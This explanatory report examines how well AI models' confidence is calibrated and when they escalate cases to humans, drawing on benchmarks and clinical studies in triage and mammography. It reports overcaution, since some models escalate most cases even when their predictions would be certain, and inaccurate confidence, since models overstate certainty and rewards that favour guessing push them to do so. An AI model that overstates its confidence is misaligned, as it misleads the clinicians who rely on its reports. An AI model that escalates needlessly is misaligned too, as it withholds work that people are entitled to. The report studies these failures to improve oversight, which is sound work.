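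Someone has to keep checking recent flags to notice drift. A fall from 80% correct to 50% is easy to see, because about 15 of every 30 flags would be correct instead of 24. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% takes about 420 flags with a one-sided 5% test and 80% power, and the hospital may have changed again by the time that many have been checked.

### Mistakes that nobody checks

Often, an AI can learn whether it was right only when a human reviews the case. This resembles the selective labels problem, except that the AI's own confidence determines which cases get labels.

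With the earlier costs of $10 for a review and $40 for a mistake, the AI should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. For one kind of case, it is right 60% of the time, so it should always escalate. It starts by sending four of these cases to a human, and there is a 48% chance that it was right about at least three. If so, it estimates its accuracy at 75% or more and stops escalating. It then gets no more feedback on such cases, so it never corrects the estimate, and each case costs an average of $6 more than if it had escalated.

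An unlucky start does less harm than a lucky one, which can make the AI permanently overconfident. Underconfidence tends to correct itself because the AI keeps escalating. If it is right 90% of the time but does badly in the first four cases, the reviews of later cases gradually raise its estimate of its own accuracy.

Saketos and colleagues found this pattern in experiments with small language models. One version of their system relied on the average result of its past reviews. They ran it 100 times on 100,000 questions drawn from the same set of mathematics problems. It sent between 15% and 31% of the questions to the expert, depending on the run, and its extra loss compared with the best policy ranged from 11 to 10,658 units, where a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1. Across all nine combinations of model and question set, the runs that sent the fewest questions to the expert tended to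 have the largest losses.

Their main system guards against this with its pessimistic estimates. After *n* correct answers in *n* reviews, it assumes the accuracy *q* for which

*q*ⁿ = 1/(T × ln T),

where T is the total number of questions. For 100,000 questions, the right side is about 1 in 1.15 million. Even after ten correct answers in a row, the system assumes an accuracy of only 25%, because an AI that poor would still have about a one-in-a-million chance of such a record. Ignoring the queue for the expert, it needs 49 correct answers in a row before it accepts answers at a threshold of 75%. This causes some needless reviews, and a less cautious version cut the extra loss by up to a factor of four.

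Saketos and colleagues also tested a system that never learned and treated the agreement among 20 sampled answers as calibrated confidence. It worked fairly well on some mathematics questions, where agreement was close to calibrated. On medical exam questions, the two main models were right only 79% and 68% of the time when all 20 answers agreed, and the system's extra loss was 20 to 65 times that of the best learning version.

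These experiments assume that the expert is always right and that the questions keep coming from the same source. In a changing hospital, even the cautious system's accuracy could fall undetected, because the system stops collecting reviews for a kind of case once it accepts it. Error flags have the same weakness. If only flagged cases get second opinions, nobody learns how many mistakes the AI missed, and a flag that a physician dismisses without a second opinion may give the AI no feedback.

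Random checks can fill this gap. Suppose an AI acts on 100 cases a day and sends a random 2 of them to a human as well. If its accuracy falls from 97% to 80%, ten days of checks have a 79% chance of finding at least three mistakes, compared with 2% if accuracy stays at 97%. If a review costs 1 unit and a mistake costs 10, the checks cost 2 units a day. After the fall in accuracy, acting on all 100 cases would cost 100 units a day more than having humans review them.

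## How well calibrated are current AI models, and can they be corrected?

Most tested models are overconfident, but the size and direction of the error depend on the model and the task. On one set of medical exam questions, Mistral 7B gave an average confidence of 99% but was right half the time, while GPT-5 was slightly underconfident. Developers can correct much of this error if they have enough past cases with known outcomes, though a correction that works on one kind of case may fail on another.

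### Inferring confidence from what models escalate

In April 2026, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on five tasks, using a smaller and a larger model from each of the Qwen, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families. The oldest, Mixtral 8x7B, came out in 2023, and none is among today's leading models. Four tasks used records of real human decisions: whether guests kept hotel bookings, whether a lender approved loans, whether people labelled Wikipedia comments toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. The fifth used people's answers to dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save.

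Each test had two turns. The model first read a case and predicted the human decision. It then saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. In most runs, the prompt also gave the accuracy of a simple rule for such cases, for instance that the lender approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700.

The researchers inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated, rather than asking for it. They measured the escalation rate at each accuracy level supplied in the prompt, and then with no accuracy supplied. If a model escalated 30% of cases both when the prompt gave an accuracy of 80% and when it gave none, they inferred that the model put its own accuracy at 80%. This assumes that a model treats a supplied figure the same way as its own estimate, which may not be true.

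By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of a model and a kind of case, or 66%. If errors were equally common in both directions, the figure would be about 50%. Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 4 Maverick and both Mistral models were overconfident about most kinds of case, while Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini were mostly underconfident. The models' average estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%, but their actual average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was close to its actual accuracy only because its underconfidence on some loan applications offset its overconfidence on some Wikipedia comments.

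The models also differed in how sure they had to be before they acted. GPT-5-mini switched from mostly escalating to mostly acting at an accuracy of about 53%, and GPT-5-nano at about 91%. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, extending a fitted line puts the switch above 100%, which means they would escalate more than half the time even if their predictions were certain to be right.

This switching point had little to do with overconfidence. Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimate of its own accuracy, 97%, but was still one of the most cautious models. Calibrating it would therefore not be enough to make it escalate the right cases. On the self-driving dilemmas, the six models tested escalated at least 68% of cases whether or not the prompt included an accuracy figure.

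### Teaching models the escalation rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to get two of the models to escalate when accuracy was below 75%, which is the best rule if a mistake costs 4 times as much as a review. The prompt gave the accuracy in every run, so the models only had to apply the rule. The table shows how often they made the right choice.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy supplied | 62.0% | 64.7% |
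| Costs stated as well | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning, no costs | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen unless it could also reason at length. Reasoning alone didn't help either, because Qwen made better predictions but also escalated less.

Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples showing how to read the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost of a mistake, and compare the result with the cost of a review. The model then made the right choice in 98% to 100% of cases, including on the film task, which it had not seen in training.

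When the researchers removed the accuracy from the prompt, the score fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but fine-tuning hadn't taught it to supply the probability itself, so it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. Even 84% overstates what it knew. The test used mistakes that cost 2, 4, 8, 10, 20 or 50 times as much as a review, with thresholds of 50%, 75%, 87.5%, 90%, 95% and 98%. An invented 80% is above the first two thresholds and below the other four, so the model could choose correctly in many cases without knowing anything about them. When a mistake cost 4 times as much as a review, the right choice depended much more on the case, and the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

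Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, trained six small Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models to act on their own probability estimates. They asked each model how likely an event was, then trained it to keep that estimate when the stakes changed and to choose the action that followed from it. The models became much more consistent, often in new subject areas too. However, the researchers checked whether the estimates stayed the same but not whether they were accurate, so a model that gave 90% to events that happen half the time could get a perfect score.

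### Medical exams with and without a right answer

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. One of the models was GPT-5, from 2025, and the other four date from 2024.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Correct | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81% | 83% | 0.040 |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 78% | 0.119 |
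| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 71% | 0.193 |
| Llama 3 8B | 91% | 75% | 0.171 |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 50% | 0.489 |

The researchers also added warnings that the information might be incomplete, and counted it as a failure when the models' confidence hardly fell. That judgment seems unfair. The questions had not changed and accuracy stayed about the same, so a calibrated model's confidence should not have fallen much.

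Their other test gave more worrying results. It replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which became the only right choice. GPT-4o chose it 38% of the time and GPT-5 only 19%. However, GPT-5's average confidence fell to 69%, and it gave a wrong answer with more than 80% confidence on 19% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. Escalating answers given with 80% confidence or less would therefore have caught roughly three-quarters of GPT-5's wrong answers but less than a third of GPT-4o's.

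Models may be less well calibrated on questions about images. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested open models from the InternVL3, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen3-VL families on questions about medical images and found all of them overconfident. Larger models were no less overconfident, and overconfidence was greater when the models had to write an answer instead of choosing one.

### Emergency triage

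Newer models are good at telling which patients need emergency care. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 on 576 written cases, 64 of them emergencies. Each model gave a probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, a recommendation. The probabilities had AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99, which means the models nearly always gave an emergency a higher probability than a non-emergency.

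In an earlier test on the same cases, ChatGPT Health, a consumer service reportedly based on GPT-5-mini, recognised only 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital unnecessarily. Yamin and colleagues think much of this came from an unstated preference for avoiding needless referrals. When they told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was 5 or 10 times as bad as a needless referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by about half, with no increase in needless referrals. But ChatGPT Health had missed more emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would explain, and the 64 emergencies were variations on a smaller number of cases.

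A model with a good AUROC can still be poorly calibrated, and its most dangerous errors may come with no drop in confidence. *ELICITED* (2026) tested models that had to question a patient before judging how urgent the case was. Most models were at least as confident when they badly underestimated the urgency as when they were right. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident when they made these errors, so escalation based on confidence is more likely to work for them.

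A low calibration error can also be misleading in triage. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) examined small models designed to give a quick decision and a probability. One model, Laya-421M, had a calibration error of only 0.025 when asked whether patients needed immediate care, but it answered no in 85% of cases and missed two-thirds of the patients in the most urgent category. On a multiple-choice version of the task, larger models were right at least 97% of the time but had calibration errors of 0.073 to 0.108 because they were slightly underconfident. Choosing a model by its calibration error would therefore have favored Laya-421M, despite the urgent cases it missed.

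### Agents

Confidence seems less useful when a model does a long piece of work than when it answers a question. In a test of 2,004 decisions by Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, stated confidence was a useful signal for structured question answering but little use for fixing bugs in real software projects. This may be partly because a bug fix can fail due to something elsewhere in the program that the model never looked at. These are older models, and the difference between the two kinds of task is more reliable than the exact figures.

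When an agent chooses between a few options, the probabilities the model assigns to them may be a better measure of confidence than a number it gives when asked. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so if the options are labelled A, B and C, a developer can read the probability of each label directly. *LoMASA* (Liu and Du, 2026) used this method with Qwen3.6-35B, a 2026 model that helped salespeople decide whether to commit to a price quote. The option probabilities had a calibration error (ECE) of 0.016, compared with 0.125 for the confidence the model stated in words. They were also better at ranking the decisions by how likely they were to be wrong.

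Liu and Du used separate cases to set thresholds meant to keep errors to at most 10%. In the test, 10.6% of the commitment decisions that the system settled itself were wrong, so the thresholds worked almost as intended. However, a simple pricing rule was equally accurate on those decisions, and the quotes were simulated. The system also missed 15 of 49 risky cases that the fixed rules didn't cover.

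### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often they guess at difficult factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

So the rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right, including those it declined or answered only partially. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) give these figures for October and November.

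| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

A hallucination rate of 59% means that a model gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it didn't get right, not to 59% of all questions. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right and has a net score of 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It therefore gets about 12% wrong and leaves about 9% without a full answer, so its hallucination rate is about 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon gets 58% right and about 5% wrong, and leaves about 37% without a full answer.

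If a human has to handle every question that the AI leaves, then for every 100 questions Carbon needs 28 more reviews than Fable 5.2 but makes about 7 fewer mistakes. Carbon is the better choice if avoiding a mistake is worth more than about 4 reviews.

The hallucination rate doesn't measure calibration, because the models don't have to state a confidence. A perfectly calibrated model could have a high rate if it answered at 20% confidence, and a model that never answered would have a rate of zero. But a system that relies on the model to decline questions it can't answer correctly needs a low rate. Carbon's rate falls to 4% at medium effort, so changing the effort setting can affect how many cases reach a human.

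### Why rewarding guesses leads to overconfidence

Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right then earns an average of 0.1 points by guessing and 0 by admitting that it doesn't know, so it should always guess. Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out that this gives both the models and the companies training them a reason to attempt every question. If a wrong answer loses *k* points instead, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above

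*k*/(1 + *k*).

The benchmark in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) penalises wrong answers but not declined ones. Under this kind of scoring, a larger penalty means a model should be more confident before it answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point and declining earns 0, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 50% for a penalty of 1 point, or above 90% for a penalty of 9 points.

If training rewards only right answers, a model that guesses gets the same reward whether it states 10% confidence or 99%, so it has no incentive to state its confidence accurately. Some rewards even encourage a model to misstate its confidence. Suppose a model gains its stated confidence *q* when it is right and loses *q* when it is wrong. If it is right 60% of the time, its average reward is 0.6*q* − 0.4*q* = 0.2*q*, which is highest when it states 100% confidence. People who rate answers during training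 would have a similar effect if they preferred answers that sounded certain.

Training questions may matter too. Tahermazandarani and colleagues suggest that models rarely learn to decline to answer because nearly all their training questions have an answer. But changing the rewards won't remove every error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, from OpenAI, shows that learning to predict text would lead a model to produce some errors even if the text contained none. Rewards can still train a model to express doubt when it is likely to be wrong.

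### Scoring rules that reward honest confidence

A scoring rule gives a forecast a score once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the probability it really assigns, and strictly proper if every other number does worse. The Brier score, described earlier, is strictly proper. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states *q*, its average Brier score is

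*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Lower scores are better. The stated number doesn't affect the last term, and the first term is zero only when *q* = *p*. A model with a 60% chance of being right averages 0.24 if it states 60% and 0.40 if it states 100%.

The logarithmic score, also called cross-entropy, charges −ln *q* when the answer is right and −ln(1 − *q*) when it is wrong. Its average is lowest when

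*p*/*q* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*),

which again means *q* = *p*. It is much harsher on false certainty, because a model that states 100% and is wrong gets an infinitely bad score. Language models train on this score when they learn to predict the next word, which may be why Liu and Du's option probabilities were so much better calibrated than the confidence the model stated in words.

You can't train a model on the Brier score alone if it also chooses the answer. It could give an answer it knew to be wrong, state 0% confidence, and score perfectly. One solution is to give a point for a right answer and subtract the Brier score. An honest model then earns an average of

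*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*²,

so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its real probability.

A proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. *Calibrating Conditional Risk* (Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that minimising the Brier score or cross-entropy recovers the true probabilities if the model can represent them. That is a strong assumption for medical cases, and training also requires many cases with known outcomes. Even then, calibration may improve while discrimination does not, as in the earlier experiment by Wang, Luo and colleagues.

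Some developers now sell models trained to be calibrated. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) evaluates one of them, Jev, on triage and reports TypeSafe AI's statement that it trained Jev with "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions". A hospital would still have to check such a model on its own patients.

### Recalibrating with past cases

If you have past cases with known outcomes that the model didn't see in training, you can use them to adjust its confidence without retraining it.

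Temperature scaling is the simplest method. A model produces a raw score *z* for each possible answer, and the adjusted probability of answer *i* is

exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*).

The temperature *T* is the number that gives the best average logarithmic score on the past cases. A *T* above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, which corrects overconfidence. Suppose a model gives 95% to one of two answers, or odds of 19 to 1. With *T* = 2, the odds become the square root of 19, or about 4.4 to 1, so the confidence falls to 81%. A confidence of 99% falls to 91%. If *T* is below 1, confidence rises.

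Rescaling can work very well. In the audit of small models, it reduced Tev1-4B's triage calibration error from 0.108 to about 0.015. It also corrected overconfidence on a language test. With Liu and Du's sales assistant, it halved the calibration error for whether to escalate, but slightly increased the error for whether to commit, where the probabilities were already good.

Because *T* is a single number, it can't raise confidence on loans and lower it on Wikipedia comments, as GPT-5-mini would need, unless you fit a separate temperature for each kind of case. Temperature scaling also requires the model's raw scores, which many companies don't provide. *ConfTriage* (2026), a system for judging whether lung nodules are malignant, instead takes the confidence *c* that a language model states in words. It converts *c* into log odds, ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)), and then applies Platt scaling, which multiplies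 the log odds by one fitted number and adds another. The added number can correct a model that generally overestimates the probability of cancer. *ConfTriage* sends uncertain cases to another AI, a specialist image classifier, rather than to a doctor.

Isotonic regression is more flexible. It allows any correction that never gives a lower confidence to a case that originally had a higher one. Suppose you have 100 past answers at each of four confidence levels:

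| Stated confidence | Correct | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55 of 100 | 52.5% |
| 70% | 50 of 100 | 52.5% |
| 80% | 72 of 100 | 72% |
| 90% | 84 of 100 | 84% |

Answers given at 70% confidence were correct less often than those given at 60%, so the method merges the two groups and assigns both their average accuracy. The other levels get their observed frequencies. This can correct a model that is overconfident at some levels and underconfident at others, but it needs more data because each corrected value depends on the cases near it. Even with 100 cases, the 84% figure has a margin of error of about 7 points.

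All these corrections depend on new cases being similar to the ones used to fit them. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) cites a study in which corrections fitted in one domain made calibration worse in about a third of transfers to another. A hospital that buys a model with a correction fitted elsewhere should test the corrected model on local cases before using it to decide what to escalate.

### Asking the same question several times

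Saketos and colleagues measured confidence by the agreement between repeated answers, which requires no access to raw scores. But asking ten times takes ten times as much compute, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain. Even unanimous answers were often wrong on their medical exam questions, so agreement needs recalibrating too.

Ten answers also give a coarse measure of confidence, because the share that agree can't fall between 90% and 100%. This matters for the robots Derner studied, which must execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. The penalty is 20 units for executing an unsafe instruction, 2 for asking about an unsafe one and 1 for asking about a clear one. If an instruction is either clear or unsafe, the robot should execute it only when the probability that it is clear is above 18/19, or about 95%, so nine votes out of ten are too few. A unanimous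 vote is enough only if unanimous votes were right more often than that in past cases. If they were right 93% of the time, the robot will never execute anything, and at 96% it will execute every instruction that gets a unanimous vote for "clear". With two of the six model set-ups, a system that relied on votes alone never executed a clear instruction.

Derner's solution was to combine the votes with the model's graded scores for how ambiguous, infeasible or risky the instruction was, and to calibrate the result on household instructions. The system executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests, though by the rule of three, the true rate of executing them could still be as high as about 2%. It had significantly lower losses than simpler methods in all 18 comparisons on household tasks. When Derner used it without changes in two new settings, a production cell and a mobile robot,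 it was significantly better in only 9 of 18 comparisons, though never significantly worse.

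## What has happened when such systems were tried with clinicians?

In breast screening, AI flags led radiologists to find cancers that two colleagues had missed. A large randomised trial found that an AI could be used to choose which mammograms needed a second reader without more cancers being diagnosed between screenings. In Kenyan clinics, other physicians judged that AI flags improved clinicians' decisions, but a randomised trial found no clear benefit to patients. When an AI told clinicians that it was withholding its advice, they missed more treatments. Most of these studies measured outcomes, not whether the AI's confidence was calibrated.

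### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health and OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, first tested AI Consult on a large scale from January to April 2025. Korom and colleagues report that Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half, the AI ran in the background and logged its alerts without showing them, so the researchers could see how clinicians handled a problem when nobody pointed it out.

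At the start, the AI's first response to at least one part of the visit was a red alert in about 45% of visits. Whether or not clinicians saw the alerts, 35% to 40% of visits initially ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda then made the tool more reliable, had colleagues coach each other, and told clinicians how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who didn't. Clinicians who saw the alerts also came to trigger fewer of them, and by the end the AI's first response was red in 35% of their visits.

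A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits from the written records, without knowing which clinicians had the AI. In the main part of the study, clinicians with the AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that about 49% of visits with the AI had a treatment error, compared with about 57% of visits without it.

The ratings also show how often the panel found an error for each colour. AI Consult gives no probabilities, so these error rates are the closest thing to a reliability diagram for it.

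| Final colour | Errors in history | Errors in tests | Errors in diagnosis | Errors in treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33% | 29% | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 23% | 33% | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 15% | 31% | 21% | 34% |

The colours give some information about diagnosis and treatment, but none about whether the clinician ordered the right tests. Even among green treatment plans, a third contained an error. Clinicians may ignore yellow, yet more than half of the yellow treatment plans contained an error.

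These figures are for the last alert of each visit. Clinicians who saw the alerts had already dealt with some of them, and may have had good reasons to leave the others, so the first alerts could have been right more often. The panel's ratings were also unreliable, since two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only a little better than chance about whether the treatment contained an error (a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Even a perfect AI would therefore seem to raise false alarms when judged against these ratings.

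Clinicians rated about an eighth of the tool's responses, and 95% of those ratings were a thumbs up. One clinician complained of getting a red alert for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient vomited everything. The median visit also took 16 minutes instead of 13.

One of the patients who died was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician was in the group without alerts. The AI had raised several red alerts, which the clinician didn't see, about the need to check the heart and lungs more closely. The case is weaker evidence for showing clinicians the alerts than it seems, because an AI that raises a red alert in nearly half of all visits will often have raised one before a death.

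The study found no clear effect on how patients felt. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of the patients reached in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

### The randomised trial

In a stricter test that followed almost immediately, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and having a missed diagnosis.

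Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction of the difference probably changed because the groups were unevenly distributed among the clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with the AI and only 24 saw one without it.

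The trial rules out a large harm but not a modest benefit. Its planners aimed to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, but few medical interventions halve the failure rate of ordinary primary care. Detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital stays would have required more than 100,000 patients.

Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. They rated the AI's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers thought the clinician's choice about following it was unjustified in 716 cases. At most 195 of those were cases where the clinician followed the advice fully, so the reviewers thought the choice was unjustified in at least 521 of the other 805.

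The reviewers judged the advice, not whether the clinician had made a mistake, so 918 is not a count of correct flags. For example, "Check the oxygen level again" may be good advice even for a patient who was already getting the right treatment.

Good advice did little for patients partly because clinicians fully followed only a fifth of it. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, whereas in the earlier study unresolved alerts fell only after Penda started coaching and ranking clinicians. Another possible reason is that most of the errors don't matter much within two weeks. The earlier panel saw a treatment error in about half of the visits, but treatment failed for only 2% of the patients in the trial. This suggests that L, the harm used to set the threshold for a second opinion, is probably small for a typical red alert.

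The AI group's notes were clearly better, and reviewers were more likely to rate its treatment plans as appropriate. But clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so the notes may have improved more than the care. For example, the groups did not differ detectably in the share of feverish patients for whom clinicians made the right decision about antibiotics.

Two weeks is also a short follow-up. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Njeri, a clinician in Nairobi, heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and credits AI Consult with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. "That child would have just gone home," she said. In that case, a phone call 14 days later might well have found nothing wrong.

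### A second look at mammograms

Breast screening is a better place to count correct flags, because a biopsy can settle whether a woman has cancer. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. An AI can then flag mammograms that both cleared, which is very close to the shadowing proposal.

*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes the use of such a system at four screening sites in Hungary. If the AI flagged a mammogram that two radiologists had cleared, another radiologist looked at it and decided whether to call the woman back for more tests. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system in Germany, but there the flagged cases went to a meeting of several radiologists.

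The German PRAIM study used a more selective flag, called a safety net. The alert appeared only after a radiologist had judged a mammogram unsuspicious, and the same radiologist then decided whether to reconsider (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

| | Flags that humans reviewed | Women recalled | Cancers found | Flags per cancer |
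|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and colleagues, pilot | 1,024 | 22 | 13 | 79 |
| Ng and colleagues, routine use | 1,186 | 48 | 11 | 108 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 861 | 149 | 10 | 86 |
| Eisemann and colleagues | 2,233 | 541 | 204 | 11 |

In Hungary, about 1% of the flags led to a cancer being found, and the reviewing radiologists dismissed 97% of them. That is far below the high confidence that the 2021 commenter asked for. Flagging these cases may still be worthwhile, because looking at a mammogram again takes little time and finding a cancer early matters a great deal. Over both phases, each extra cancer found took about 92 more readings and two needless recalls.

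But an average can hide how few cancers the lowest-scoring flags find. Before routine use, the sites had already raised the AI's threshold to fit their workload. The researchers then calculated that an even higher threshold would have produced 457 flags instead of 1,186 and still caught 10 of the 11 cancers. The other 729 flags yielded only one cancer. I expect many clinics would choose the higher threshold if they saw that number, although one case is too few to be sure of the rate.

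About 9% of the safety net's alerts in PRAIM were correct, probably because the AI triggered it for only the most suspicious 1.5% of mammograms. Radiologists changed their assessment after 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts. Nobody knows yet how many of the 1,156 alerts they rejected were correct, because missed cancers take years to show up. The Hungarian study has the same gap because it had only two to nine months of follow-up, and its lead author worked for the company that makes the AI.

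We can also work out what happened when the AI and the radiologists disagreed from the totals in the study by Lehnen and colleagues. A case counts as suspicious to the radiologists if at least one of the two radiologists found it suspicious.

| Who found it suspicious | Cases | Cancers | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI and the radiologists | 362 | 92 | 25% |
| Only the AI | 861 | 10 | 1.2% |
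| Only the radiologists | 1,041 | 13 | 1.2% |

The AI gave its highest score to 1,223 mammograms, and 102 of these women (8%) had cancer. An AI that stated an 8% risk for all of them would be calibrated on average. But when both radiologists had cleared the mammogram, the risk was only 1.2%. These data illustrate the earlier point about disagreement, since a flag that ignores the radiologists' opinion is badly overconfident in the cases where it is needed.

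All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a type that tends to grow slowly. Four of the 13 cancers that radiologists caught and the AI missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type. Flagging a slow-growing cancer prevents less harm, so the flag needs a higher probability of being right to be worth the same trouble.

### Sending mammograms to one reader or two

The Swedish MASAI trial used an AI's score to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the top score of 10, and one read the rest. The software also gave the radiologists decision support as they read.

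This is a form of self-doubt escalation, even though the score measures the risk of cancer and not the AI's uncertainty, because in screening the two rise together. In the German study, even among women whose mammograms scored 10, only 8% had cancer. "No cancer" is therefore the likelier answer for both groups, and the AI's uncertainty is greatest for mammograms that score 10.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the results of the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to this system or to the usual two readers. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it, and they had 44% fewer mammograms to read with the AI. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with the AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it.

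That last result is the most valuable one here because cancers that turn up later show how many the system missed, which the number found at screening does not. If one reader had been too few for the low-scoring scans, the rate of these later cancers should have risen. But the trial can't separate the effect of the routing from that of the decision support, and it did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

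In PRAIM, the AI tagged 59% of the mammograms in the AI group as normal. Radiologists still read them, but spent a median of 16 seconds on each, compared with 30 seconds for mammograms without a tag or alert. They found 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged mammograms. Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged mammograms. The workload would have fallen by 57%, and radiologists would still have found 16.7% more cancers than in the control group, compared with 17.6% more in the real study.

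I'm less comfortable with the 20 than with the rest of this. If the tag makes radiologists less careful, they will miss cancers in mammograms tagged normal, and the tag will look more accurate than it is. In the control group, where radiologists reported without the AI viewer, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms that the AI had classed as normal, or about 1 in 4,300, compared with 1 in 7,700 in the AI group. The difference could have other causes, because radiologists chose which viewer to use, sometimes after seeing the tag.

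The same self-selection affects the main result, so the researchers had to correct for it statistically. After the correction, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it. More than half of the extra cancers were DCIS, an early form that might never have caused trouble.

### When the AI declines to answer

In 2020, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google published a field study of an AI that looked for diabetic eye disease in photographs taken by nurses at clinics in Thailand. The AI rejected about a fifth of the images for poor quality, often because the room was too bright. Patients whose images were rejected were supposed to see an eye specialist, even if the nurse saw nothing wrong in the picture. For some, this meant a trip to another hospital, and the nurses found it frustrating.

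The AI was judging the photograph here, not its own confidence in a diagnosis, but the same problem arises with any kind of escalation. A referral that seems minor to the designers may take a patient a day of travel, and the escalation threshold should reflect that.

Designers also tend to assume that when the AI hands a case back, clinicians will decide as they would have without the AI. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this in an online survey of 259 clinicians. Each clinician read about patients with acute breathing trouble and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were contributing to it.

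The clinicians first judged three patients alone. For the next six, some saw all of the AI's predictions, while others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to mislead them. The researchers had hand-picked the predictions to hide, and only about 10% of those were right. The table shows how clinicians did on the questions those predictions addressed.

| | Accuracy | Missed when present | Diagnosed when absent |
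|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 39% | 27% |
| Bad predictions shown | 56% | 44% | 43% |
| Bad predictions hidden | 64% | 46% | 21% |

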